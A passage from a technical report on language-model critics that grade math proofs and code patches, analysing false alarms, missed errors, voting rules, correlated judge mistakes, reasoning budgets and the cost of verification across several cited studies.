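| 8 | 14.9% | 33.7% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 56.0% | 99.7% |

The first few checks add far more detections than false alarms. But if each check has a 2% false-alarm rate, going from 8 checks to 16 raises the detection rate by about 5 points and the false-alarm rate by almost 13. To keep the rule's overall false-alarm rate at 5% with eight checks, each check's rate could be at most 0.64%.

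Per-step critique has a worse tradeoff than the last column suggests, because only one check looks directly at the first wrong step, while every check can reject a correct one. The chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution also grows with its length. At 2% per step, it reaches 26% for a solution with 15 steps.

Experiments show fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 mini judge 300 olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the human-graded set that Grayzel also used. Their method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. They scored only the verdict on each whole proof, and counted a proof as correct only if the human graders gave it full marks. A single check accepted 92.3% of the correct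 proofs and, judging by its F1 score, detected about 68% of the flawed ones. The full method accepted 85.7% of the correct proofs and detected 84.2% of the flawed ones.

The false-alarm rate rose from 7.7% to 14.3%. Seven independent checks at 7.7% each would have rejected 43% of the correct proofs. One reason the actual rate was lower may be that a check of half a proof raises fewer false alarms than a check of the whole. Another is that the checks aren't independent, because the critic keeps objecting to the same few proofs, as happened with the repeated votes of Nie and colleagues.

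Suppose 10% of correct solutions each have a 20% chance of drawing an objection from any one check, and the rest never draw one. The average rate is 2% per check, but eight checks reject only 8.3% of correct solutions, and no number of checks can reject more than 10%. For a given average rate, the formula for independent checks gives the highest share of correct solutions that repeated critiques of the same solution could reject.

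Shared weaknesses also limit detection. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models a family of critics that all miss certain errors, so adding more of them never catches those errors. If the critics in the table all missed the same 20% of errors, 8 checks would detect 75.4% of errors and 16 would detect 79.7%. The extra eight checks would add only 4.3 points of detection but still add 13 points of false alarms. The paper recommends adding new kinds of evidence, such as tools, formal checks or human expertise, instead of more critics from the same family.

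### Objections that spread to later steps

In a single long critique, the critic's earlier judgements become part of the input for its later ones. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked a step as incorrect, it became more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect too. They call this "step label interference" and attribute it to the fact that language models generate each word based on the words before it. They don't report how often it happens or describe an experiment that isolates it.

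Suppose a critic checks a correct solution to the van problem, which finds that the return drive takes 3 hours, the trip takes 5 hours and the average speed is 48 km/h. If the critic wrongly objects to step 1 and therefore rejects steps 2 to 4, one mistake produces four false alarms. The three later ones do not affect a step-level verdict, which names only the first wrong step, or a whole-solution verdict under the any-objection rule, which is already wrong after the objection to step 1. They matter when the score counts every step, or when someone uses the labels to decide which parts of a solution to keep.

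When a critic finds a real error, rejecting the steps that follow from it is correct on *Hard2Verify*, whose graders also fail those steps. An experimenter could measure how far a false objection spreads by inserting one into a critique of a correct solution and counting how many later steps the critic then rejects. Checking each step in a separate call prevents this spread if the calls don't share their verdicts, but each call gives the critic another chance to object.

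The same dependence on earlier text limits how much a forced second look can help. A critic that has talked itself into a mistaken objection starts its "Let me double check" from that objection, and more reasoning from there only makes the objection more detailed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that judges gave arguments when they rejected correct answers. On ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples, these judges typically derived a slightly wrong rule and then rejected the correct answer because it didn't fit. A critic of the van solution would do the same if it calculated the average speed as the mean of 60 and 40 and rejected 48 because it isn't 50.

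### Minor faults and excessive demands

Critics sometimes reject correct work because of a real but unimportant fault, or because it doesn't meet a requirement that isn't in the problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents for research in economic theory, reports that the AI verifier objected to mismatched conventions and asked for unnecessary generality, and that a human had to separate these objections from the real problems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which its own verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and found that the verifier was wrong on 13. It was too lenient on 10 of these, accepting proofs that left out an important step. It was too strict on the other three. It rejected two because they reused a pattern of argument without stating the analogy explicitly enough, and the third because recovering the intended statement took an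 additional assumption.

Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejections that counted as false alarms in their tests on IMO-GradingBench. They called an objection critical if it found an error the human graders had missed, minor if the fault was a typo or easy to fix, and nonsense if the critic had misunderstood the problem.

| Critic | Rejections read | Nonsense objections | Minor faults | Critical errors the graders missed |
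|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

On the full 1,000-proof benchmark, GPT-5 mini rejected 15% of the proofs labelled correct. If the 20 rejected proofs that the researchers read are typical, half of the rejected proofs were flawed, and GPT-5 mini raised nonsense objections to only about 3% of the proofs labelled correct. When Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected proofs labelled correct, it was nearly always wrong. The review favours the researchers' own method, and the line between minor and critical errors is a matter of judgement. Even so, it suggests that false-alarm rates on hard proofs become less reliable as critics improve, because a better critic finds more of the graders' mistakes and is marked down for rejecting those proofs.

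How strict the instructions are may matter more when a critic thinks for longer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of whether a solution is correct, once with a limit of 10 tokens for a one-word verdict and once with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The judges also saw a reference solution or answer. The researchers repeated the test on five models with a system prompt telling the judge to be strict. The figures are the change in the accuracy of whole-solution verdicts when that prompt was added.

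| Critic | Effect of the strict prompt at 10 tokens | Effect at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | −5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | −1.4 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The strict prompt seriously harmed only two of the models, and only when they reasoned at length. The researchers attribute Phi-4-mini's drop to second-guessing correct answers. The other three models barely changed, so a strict prompt doesn't always do harm when models reason at length.

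A similar pattern appears in misinformation detection, where a model labels social media claims real or fake. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, compared two reasoning models with two models that had no long thinking phase. The reasoning models went through more verification steps and called more claims fake, which the researchers call over-verification. In their explanation, a single step that points to "fake" tends to decide the verdict, which amounts to an any-objection rule inside one critique.

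They also measured what each verification step contributed by deleting it and checking how confident a small model remained in the verdict. In nearly half of GPT-OSS-120B's explanations, deleting almost any one step made the small model more confident. This shows that many steps were unnecessary, but not that they caused the wrong labels. The reasoning models differed from the others in both their training and the number of checks they ran, so either could explain their tendency to say "fake".

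### Long critiques and hard solutions

Khalifa and colleagues found that inaccurate critiques are longer, but this correlation could arise because harder problems lead to both longer critiques and more errors, even if the extra thinking does no harm. Suppose a critic spends 1,500 tokens on each easy solution and judges 90% of them correctly, and spends 7,500 tokens on each hard one and judges 50% correctly. Its long critiques are wrong five times as often as its short ones. But if it would judge only 40% of the hard ones correctly with 1,500 tokens, the extra thinking helped, and a cap at 3,000 tokens might lower its accuracy. The untuned 14B model did fail to give a verdict more often on Omni-MATH, the harder set, than on OlympiadBench.

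A critic may also reason at length because it can't settle on an answer, as with the continued fraction. Stopping it at 3,000 tokens would save money but would not produce the right verdict.

Research on models that solve problems suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain how long they reason. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, classified the reasoning steps of four open models and found a higher share of reflective steps on the easier MATH-500 set than on AIME competition problems. When a model rechecked an earlier result, it confirmed that result 85% to 95% of the time. If critics behave similarly, most of the extra tokens in a long critique don't affect the verdict.

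In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after each step, forced an answer and noted where the right answer first appeared. The early and late answers come from the same reasoning on the same problem, so difficulty can't explain a difference between them. They distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer and still ends with it, from harmful overthinking, where it ends with a wrong one. VL-Rethinker, one of the models they tested, got 79.2% right on the visual benchmark VMCBench when it finished its reasoning, and would have got 87.0% right if it had always stopped at the first right answer. Methods that stopped models early reduced verbose overthinking by up to half but didn't reduce harmful overthinking.

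No operator could stop a model at its first right answer without already knowing that answer. Measuring overthinking against that point would also be misleading for critics. A critic that guessed "correct" or "incorrect" at random at each of ten points would reach the right verdict at least once 99.9% of the time, so nearly all of its final mistakes would look like harmful overthinking. A fair test has to compare verdicts at the same points for every solution, without choosing the best point afterwards.

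*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also distinguishes wasted thinking from thinking that lowers accuracy. It examined six models on problems from four groups of benchmarks, and on average 64.3% of their thinking tokens came after the point of highest accuracy. A larger share of this surplus thinking did not imply a larger loss of accuracy. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, drops were relatively more common than gains. The surplus also varied between 16 attempts by the same model at the same question. An experimenter could use that variation to compare long and short critiques of one solution, although a critique might be long because it had gone wrong.

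### Experiments that vary only the budget

To find out whether extra thinking itself causes false alarms, an experimenter has to set the budget instead of observing how much the critic chose to use. A controlled test would work as follows:

1. Choose a set of solutions with reliable labels and plenty of correct ones.
2. Run the same critic, with the same prompt, on every solution at every budget, several times each.
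3. Record how many thinking tokens the critic used, since a higher setting doesn't always produce more thinking.
4. Report missed errors, false alarms and missing verdicts separately at each budget.
5. Have people read the new objections without knowing which budget produced them, to find any that are right.

False alarms are often rare, so comparing their rates takes many correct solutions. Reliably distinguishing a 5% false-alarm rate from a 10% one takes about 430 correct solutions per budget if each budget gets its own set, and usually fewer if both budgets share one. ProcessBench has enough correct solutions for this test (1,179), but each published experiment lacks part of the design the test needs.

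| Study | What changed | Same critic on the same work | Separate error rates | Effect on correct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Forced rounds of checking | Yes | No, F1 only | Unknown |
| Laddha and colleagues | 10 or 8,192 tokens | Yes | No, accuracy only | Unknown |
| Wang, Miao and colleagues | Ordinary or reasoning model | No | Yes | More claims labelled fake |
| Shen and colleagues | Effort setting | Yes | Yes | No change for Opus 5.5; a rise, then a partial fall, for Haiku 5.5 |
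| Kim and colleagues | One critique or one per step | Yes | Yes | Almost three times as many right answers rejected |
| Huang and colleagues | One check or up to seven | Yes | Yes | Rejections rose from 7.7% to 14.3% |

The clearest increases in false alarms come from adding separate checks and rejecting a step if any of them objects. There is much weaker evidence that longer thinking within one critique has the same effect. The code-review study, the only one in the table that varied a single critique's effort and reported both error rates, found no consistent rise. It had only 35 correct patches, so one extra rejection raises the false-alarm rate by almost 3 points, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

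Laddha and colleagues have far more data, with 64,824 judgements for each model at each budget, and their results are mixed. On three sets of mathematics problems, 8 of 13 models were more accurate with a one-word verdict than after reasoning, typically by 2 to 7 points on the sets where the one-word verdict helped. On three sets that test common sense and general knowledge, 8 of the 13 were more accurate after reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The researchers suggest that a mathematics judge with a reference answer only has to compare two answers, so reasoning adds little.

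The design can't show that reasoning caused the losses on mathematics, because the prompt for one-word verdicts also told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the other asked it to reason step by step. The labels also depend only on the final answer, so a judge that reasoned carefully and objected to a faulty step in a solution with a correct answer would lose points.

Some evidence goes against the idea that thinking makes critics too strict. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long thinking phase, rejected all 247 correct proofs. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model from the same developer, accepted 28 of the 53 flawed proofs, more than any other model tested. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 12% of the correct proofs. This study, like the misinformation study, compares different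 models, so together they show mainly that a reasoning model can be too strict or too lenient.

Judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* accepted wrong answers for a different reason than they rejected right ones. On ARC, between 89% and 100% of wrongful acceptances came from judges that adopted the proposed rule without testing it properly. The critics in the debates also agreed wrongly more often than they invented objections, in every pairing. In such cases, extra effort could plausibly correct more verdicts than it spoils, as long as the critic uses it to test the rule.

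A longer critique can also raise doubts and then dismiss them. Khalifa and colleagues give an example of a wrong verdict in which the untuned 14B model's critique raised doubts about three steps of a geometry solution, called one "a bit hand-wavy", and still concluded, with some reservations, that the solution was correct. Many of the code reviews that accepted a wrong patch had also described the defect. Whether more thinking leads to more rejections therefore depends partly on whether a critic's doubts lead it to reject, and a strict prompt or a rule that any objection means rejection can affect that without changing the reasoning budget.

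## Many cheap critiques and a vote

An operator who collects several critiques of one solution has to decide how many objections are enough to reject it. If any single objection is enough, false alarms build up as critiques are added. A majority vote removes most of these false alarms, but it also discards a correct objection that only a minority of the critiques raise. The better choice depends on how often a single critique catches the error and whether the critiques tend to make the same mistakes.

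### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that each of k critiques objects to a solution with probability p, independently of the others, and that the operator rejects the solution if at least m of them object. The probability of rejection is the sum, for every j from m to k, of:

C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j critiques from k. A majority of five needs at least three objections. If each critique catches an error 70% of the time, the chance of exactly three objections is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, the chance of four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and the chance of five is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the vote catches the error 84% of the time.

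The table applies the formula to verdicts on whole solutions. The last column is for a correct solution that each critique has a 5% chance of rejecting.

| Rule for five critiques | Detects an error that each catches 70% of the time | Detects an error that each catches 30% of the time | Rejects a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique, for comparison | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Any objection | 99.8% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
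| At least two objections | 96.9% | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| Majority (three or more) | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0.1% |

If a single critique catches an error less than half the time, a majority vote catches it even less often, and adding critiques makes this worse. If a single critique catches an error 30% of the time, a majority of 25 would catch it less than 2% of the time. With five critiques, rejecting a solution on any objection catches that error 83% of the time but also rejects 23% of correct solutions. Rejecting at two objections does better than a single critique in every column, so an operator can use that threshold instead of a majority vote or the any-objection rule.

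A vote can also leave the average detection rate unchanged. If a critique has a 70% chance of catching each error in one half of a set and a 30% chance of catching each error in the other half, it catches 50% on average. A majority vote of five critiques would catch an average of 84% of the first half and 16% of the second, which is also 50% overall. In the comparison with OSVerify, the vote's detection rate did not rise when Nie and colleagues increased the number of judgements per solution from 16 to 64.

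Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, checked the arithmetic by simulation, flipping a fixed share of verdicts known to be correct. With 35% of the verdicts wrong, a majority vote of five raised balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the accuracy on correct items) from 65.8% to 77.4%. With 65% wrong, it lowered balanced accuracy from 35.9% to 23.6%. The formula predicts 76.5% and 23.5%. The gain disappeared when all five verdicts shared the same errors. The simulation confirms how votes behave at a known error rate, but it doesn't measure the error rates of real critics.

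Voting can work with a less accurate critic when verdicts are step-level, because wrong votes can split between several steps. Suppose a critic names the right step 40% of the time and gives each of three other verdicts 20% of the time. If the operator keeps the most common of five verdicts and breaks ties at random, the result is right about 51% of the time. If the operator instead required three votes for the same step, the result would be right only 32% of the time. This may be one reason voting helped QwQ-32B-Preview so much with step-level verdicts in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

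### Correlated mistakes and effective votes

The table assumes that critics make mistakes independently, but in practice they often miss the same subtle errors. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation r between two critics' mistakes across many items. It is 0 if one critic's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err together.

The average of k independent votes, each with variance v, has variance v ÷ k. If the votes have correlation r, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. Setting this equal to v ÷ n and solving for n gives the number of independent votes that would be equally precise:

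effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five critics count as 2.8 effective votes when r = 0.2 and as 1.9 when r = 0.4. As the number of critics, k, grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 ÷ r, so no panel with r = 0.4 can exceed 2.5.

Kohli (2026) found, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine frontier judges provide about two effective votes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this result in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers. The nine models came from seven developers, and "frontier" is a loose description because they included GPT-4o mini. On 1,000 items, their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five of the models already provided 1.96.

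The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates but erred independently, and it scored about 94%. All nine real models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

These models were doing natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, rather than looking for errors in a solution. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the models' shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes, because the panel had only 2.67 effective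 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on the response pairs of RewardBench.

Asking the nine models to reason before answering raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. If critics of solutions behave the same way, a larger reasoning budget for each critique would make adding more critiques less useful, but no experiment described here tests this.

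Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured newer models on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

| Panel | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Correlation of mistakes | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
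| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Five open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different developers, yet all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their mistakes were independent. The mistakes of frontier and open-weight models were nearly uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07, so adding the five weak models to the six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes.

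But the eleven models, with 3.83 effective votes, were less accurate than the three with 1.41. The number of effective votes describes how much random variation a panel averages out, not how often its members are right, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In the example where critiques catch half of the errors 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, r is 0.16, so five critiques count as 3.05 effective votes. Their majority still catches no more errors than one critique.

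### One long critique or several short ones

The choice between one long critique and several short ones depends on how much the extra length improves detection. Shen and colleagues' code-review study gives rough figures. Haiku 5.5 caught 12 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort, for $0.002 per review, and 27 at high effort, for $0.008. Four low-effort reviews therefore cost the same as one high-effort review.

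A majority of those four reviews would need three objections. If the reviews were independent and each caught 22% of the wrong patches, a majority vote would catch about 3%, compared with 49% for the one long review. Rejecting a patch after any objection would catch at most 63% of the wrong patches and reject up to 21% of correct ones, compared with 11% for the long review. Correlated mistakes would lower both figures. Nobody ran this comparison, but the calculation shows that a majority vote works poorly while each short critique still misses most errors. If longer thinking raised each critique's detection rate from 30% to 55%, voting would be useful again, because a majority of five independent critiques would catch 59%.

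Khalifa and colleagues compared parallel and sequential critiquing at the same token budget, using their fine-tuned critic, ThinkPRM. In the parallel version, the critic wrote two or four independent critiques of a solution, and the researchers averaged their scores. In the sequential version, it wrote one critique, and the researchers forced it to continue for two or four rounds.

The results were close, with the parallel version slightly ahead when there were more candidate solutions. Another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, wrote several solutions to each of 100 competition problems, and ThinkPRM's scores determined which final answer was chosen. The test did not measure error detection, because a critic can misjudge individual solutions and still give the right answer the highest total score. With so small a difference on 100 problems, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either version on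 accuracy.

In the same setting, eight parallel critiques did about as well as four, and slightly better when there were few candidate solutions. This would happen if the critic made the remaining mistakes in nearly every critique.

Independent critiques can run in parallel, so an operator waits only as long as the slowest one takes. A mistaken objection in one critique also can't carry over to the next. As Aghajohari and colleagues point out, computation grows faster than length for standard models, so one critique of 8,000 tokens takes more computation than four of 2,000, although each of the four must read the solution. Forced continuation may have an advantage too, since a second round can build on a half-finished check instead of starting again.

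### Three cheap critics on 1,000 proofs

Grayzel tested voting on the full IMO-GradingBench set, with three open-weight models as critics: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. As in the test of effort settings, each critic had a reference solution, and a score of 6 or more counted as a pass. Grayzel chose these models after an exploratory test, partly because Gemma tended to score proofs too high and DeepSeek too low. Grayzel expected a majority vote to balance the two.

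Grayzel reports precision and recall with a passing proof as the positive case, and these convert into the rates used here. Human graders passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs and failed 659. The majority vote had a recall of 0.912, so it passed about 311 of the 341 correct proofs and rejected 30. Its precision was 0.744, so it passed about 418 proofs in total, of which about 107 were flawed. All the rates below are for verdicts on whole proofs.

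| Critic or rule | Flawed proofs passed (of 659) | Miss rate | Correct proofs rejected (of 341) | False-alarm rate | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 9.6% | 64 | 18.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 18.2% | 38 | 11.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 27.8% | 16 | 4.7% | 80.1% |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 16.2% | 30 | 8.8% | 86.3% |
| All three must pass | 45 | 6.8% | 76 | 22.3% | 87.9% |

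The any-objection rule accepts a proof only if all three critics pass it. Compared with the majority vote, it let through 62 fewer flawed proofs and rejected 46 more correct ones. It also agreed with the human graders slightly more often, but only because about two thirds of the proofs were flawed. On balanced accuracy, which gives flawed and correct proofs equal weight, the majority vote scored higher, 87.5% to 85.4%.

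Voting removed far fewer misses than it would have if the three critics' misses were independent. In that case, all three would have passed about 0.5% of the flawed proofs, or 3 proofs, but all three passed 45. Part of the overlap comes from the scoring scale. The critics could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the human graders had given 32 of those 45 proofs a 4 or a 5. A critic that found a gap in a mostly sound proof had to give it either a near-zero score or a passing one.

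Some of the 45 may also be disputable. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 of them without showing it the earlier grades, and it agreed with the three critics on 10 and with the human graders on 15. In its explanations, it often accepted the outline of a proof and then based its decision on one technical point, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

Neither rule clearly beat the best single critic. The any-objection rule scored 0.6 points higher than DeepSeek, with a 95% interval from 0.8 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Before grading the 600 proofs held out from the exploration, Grayzel recorded a prediction that the any-objection rule would win outright. It tied with the majority vote at 87.3%, and DeepSeek alone scored 87.8%. On those proofs, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS together gave the same results as all three critics, because Gemma never objected to a proof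 that both of the others passed.

The tradeoff between the rules also appeared on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 graded proofs, but the ranking of the critics changed. The majority vote missed 6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 18% of the correct ones, while the any-objection rule missed 2% and rejected 41%. DeepSeek, the best single critic on IMO-GradingBench, was the worst on ProofBench by agreement corrected for chance, and it rejected 39% of the correct proofs. Under the any-objection rule, a panel always has at least as many false alarms as its strictest member, so adding a critic without measuring its false alarms risks making the whole panel reject too many correct proofs.

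Using three different models may not be necessary. Grayzel also ran each critic three times on a sample of about 200 proofs and combined that critic's three verdicts. GPT-OSS averaged 85.1% agreement in single runs and 84.7% with a majority vote, but rejecting a proof if any run rejected it raised agreement to 88.8%. Gemma rose from 81.0% to 84.9% under the same rule. Both models miss errors more often than they raise false alarms, so the stricter rule helps them. DeepSeek, which is already strict, scored 90.1% with a majority vote and 89.5% with the stricter rule, about the same as its best single run.

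Combining critics also made the results steadier. Over four runs on the sample, the standard deviation of agreement was 2.2 points for GPT-OSS and 0.9 points for the any-objection rule over the three models. Some of the variation may come from OpenRouter sending requests to different hosts.

### Cheap and frontier critics compared on price

Grayzel also ran two frontier critics, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 of the proofs. The prices are OpenRouter's from May 2026.

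| Critic or rule | Agreement with humans | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% (average of four runs: 85.1%) | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% (average of four runs: 88.1%) | $0.0035 |
| Majority of three cheap critics | 85.5% (average of four runs: 87.4%) | $0.0087 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $0.035 |

One critique from Opus costs as much as about 100 from GPT-OSS. The three-model vote matches Opus on this sample at about a nineteenth of the price. The 95% intervals extend about 5 points either way, which is too wide to rank these critics. The data do support the narrower claim that the best cheap critics are no more than 5 points worse than either frontier model. That claim also held when Grayzel resampled whole problems instead of single proofs, a stricter test because the 200 proofs came from only 30 problems.

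The frontier models ranked proofs by quality somewhat better than the cheap critics did. The rank correlation between their scores and the human grades was 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap critics. On the full 1,000 proofs, the cheap critics' correlation rose to between 0.70 and 0.74, so the gap may come from the small sample. Grayzel ran each frontier model only once per setting, so their variation between runs is unknown.

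### Judging without a reference solution

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines critics that have no reference solution, as is the case when checking new mathematics. It compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, on olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. Each model was scored on its verdicts on whole proofs. In IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench, a proof counted as correct only if human graders gave it 7 out of 7.

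Without a reference, the small models trailed the frontier models. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini at low reasoning effort. Nearly all of the gap came from missed errors. The small models' miss rates were 13.3 points higher on average, while their false-alarm rates differed by 1.1 points. The researchers found that small models commonly accept a flawed proof by repeating the flawed argument and approving it, or by supplying a missing step themselves without counting the omission as an error.

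The reference solutions may explain why Grayzel's cheap critics kept up, but Grayzel did not rerun the critics without them. The two studies also used different prompts, pass marks and scores, and prompts alone can change the result a lot. Naik and colleagues found that a prompt demanding strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at high effort, because it made the model reject correct proofs.

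The small models were also less consistent than the frontier ones. Naik and colleagues asked each model for three verdicts on every proof and counted how often all three matched. The small models scored up to about 25% lower on this measure, and higher reasoning effort made every model more consistent. Repeating a critique can help only if the verdict sometimes changes, so inconsistency gives small models some room to improve through repetition. Extra effort may reduce that room.

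The researchers then looked for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors it was missing, using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write and refine them on 140 flawed proofs. The critic succeeded only if it named the error that GPT-5 mini had identified with the help of the reference solution; rejecting the proof was not enough. Twelve prompts together led GPT-OSS-120B to 137 of the 140 errors, while the strictest one alone led it to only 108. One of the most effective prompts made use of the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

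If one objection were enough to reject a proof, twelve prompts would reject far too many correct proofs, since single prompts had false-alarm rates of up to 37.3%. A second search therefore looked for a combination of prompts and a threshold that would balance rejecting correct proofs against accepting flawed ones. The resulting combination has twelve calls, five of which repeat a general grading prompt. The other seven use specialised prompts, such as one that checks how the proof applies known theorems. The software accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

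This threshold of five objections is more sensitive than a majority of seven. If each call independently had a 50% chance of catching an error, five or more would object 81% of the time, but seven or more would object only 39% of the time. The calls are not independent, but the specialised prompts seem to vary the verdicts more than changing the answer format does. Two prompts from the first search disagreed on 51% of the proofs, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that critics using different answer formats shared mistakes as often as critics using the same format.

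The combination raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%, ahead of both frontier models on that benchmark. The share of proofs on which its three verdicts matched rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. All four open models improved, although the researchers had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B. The baseline was a single call with each model's best prompt, while the combination used twelve calls, so the comparison can't separate the effect of varied prompts from that of extra computation.

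Making twelve calls also removes most of the price advantage. At the price Grayzel paid, twelve GPT-OSS-120B critiques cost about 1.9 cents per proof, just over half the price of one Gemini 3.1 Pro critique at its default setting. This estimate is rough because critiques without a reference may differ in length.

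## Choosing a budget: costs, stakes and escalation

A higher detection rate is worth buying only if the errors it catches would have cost more than the extra critiques and any extra false alarms. An operator can compare settings by estimating the expected cost of judging one solution:

expected cost = price + w × (miss rate) × M + (1 − w) × (false-alarm rate) × F

Here, price is what the critique costs, w is the share of incoming solutions that are flawed, M is the cost of accepting a flawed solution, and F is the cost of rejecting a correct one. The best setting is the one with the lowest total. Two settings differ by a fixed price and by their two error rates, so the higher setting pays when M is at least:

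break-even M = (extra price + (1 − w) × extra false-alarm rate × F) ÷ (w × extra detection rate)

### A worked example from code review

All the rates come from the code-review study by Shen and colleagues, which deliberately included 55 wrong patches among its 90. To estimate a realistic share of wrong patches, the researchers checked Django patches that pass the ordinary tests and found that 16.7% fail the stricter ones.

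Moving Claude Opus 5.5 from low to high effort cut its miss rate on whole patches from 67.3% to 45.5%. Out of 100 incoming patches, 16.7 would be wrong, and high effort would prevent about 3.6 of those from being accepted. Reviewing 100 patches cost $4.41 at low effort and $12.02 at high, a difference of $7.61. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort level, so false alarms don't affect the comparison. High effort is therefore worth the extra money if a miss costs more than about $2.09 ($7.61 ÷ 3.64).

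Most of that value comes from the step to medium. The table gives the break-even cost of a miss for each step at different shares of wrong patches.

| Share of patches that are wrong | Low to medium effort | Medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.51 | $2.82 |
| 16.7% | $1.51 | $8.43 |
| 5% | $5.05 | $28.16 |
| 1% | $25.25 | $140.80 |

A wrong patch that enters a codebase probably costs most teams more than $8.43 to find and repair, which would make high effort worthwhile at 16.7%. But the figure for the step from medium to high effort is based on one additional catch out of 55, and the data are compatible with high effort catching fewer errors than medium.

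The assumption that false alarms don't change is also fragile. One more rejection among the 35 correct patches would raise the false-alarm rate by 2.9 points, which means about 2.4 more rejected patches in every 100 incoming ones. If each costs $5 of a developer's time, that adds $11.90 per 100 reviews, more than the price difference between low and high effort. Under the labels the researchers set in advance, Opus rejected 3, 4 and 5 of 30 correct patches at the three effort levels. With those labels, high effort is better than low only if a miss costs more than $2.73 plus twice the cost of a false alarm.

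The prices cover the model but not the machines that ran the reviews, a cost Shen and colleagues did not record separately.
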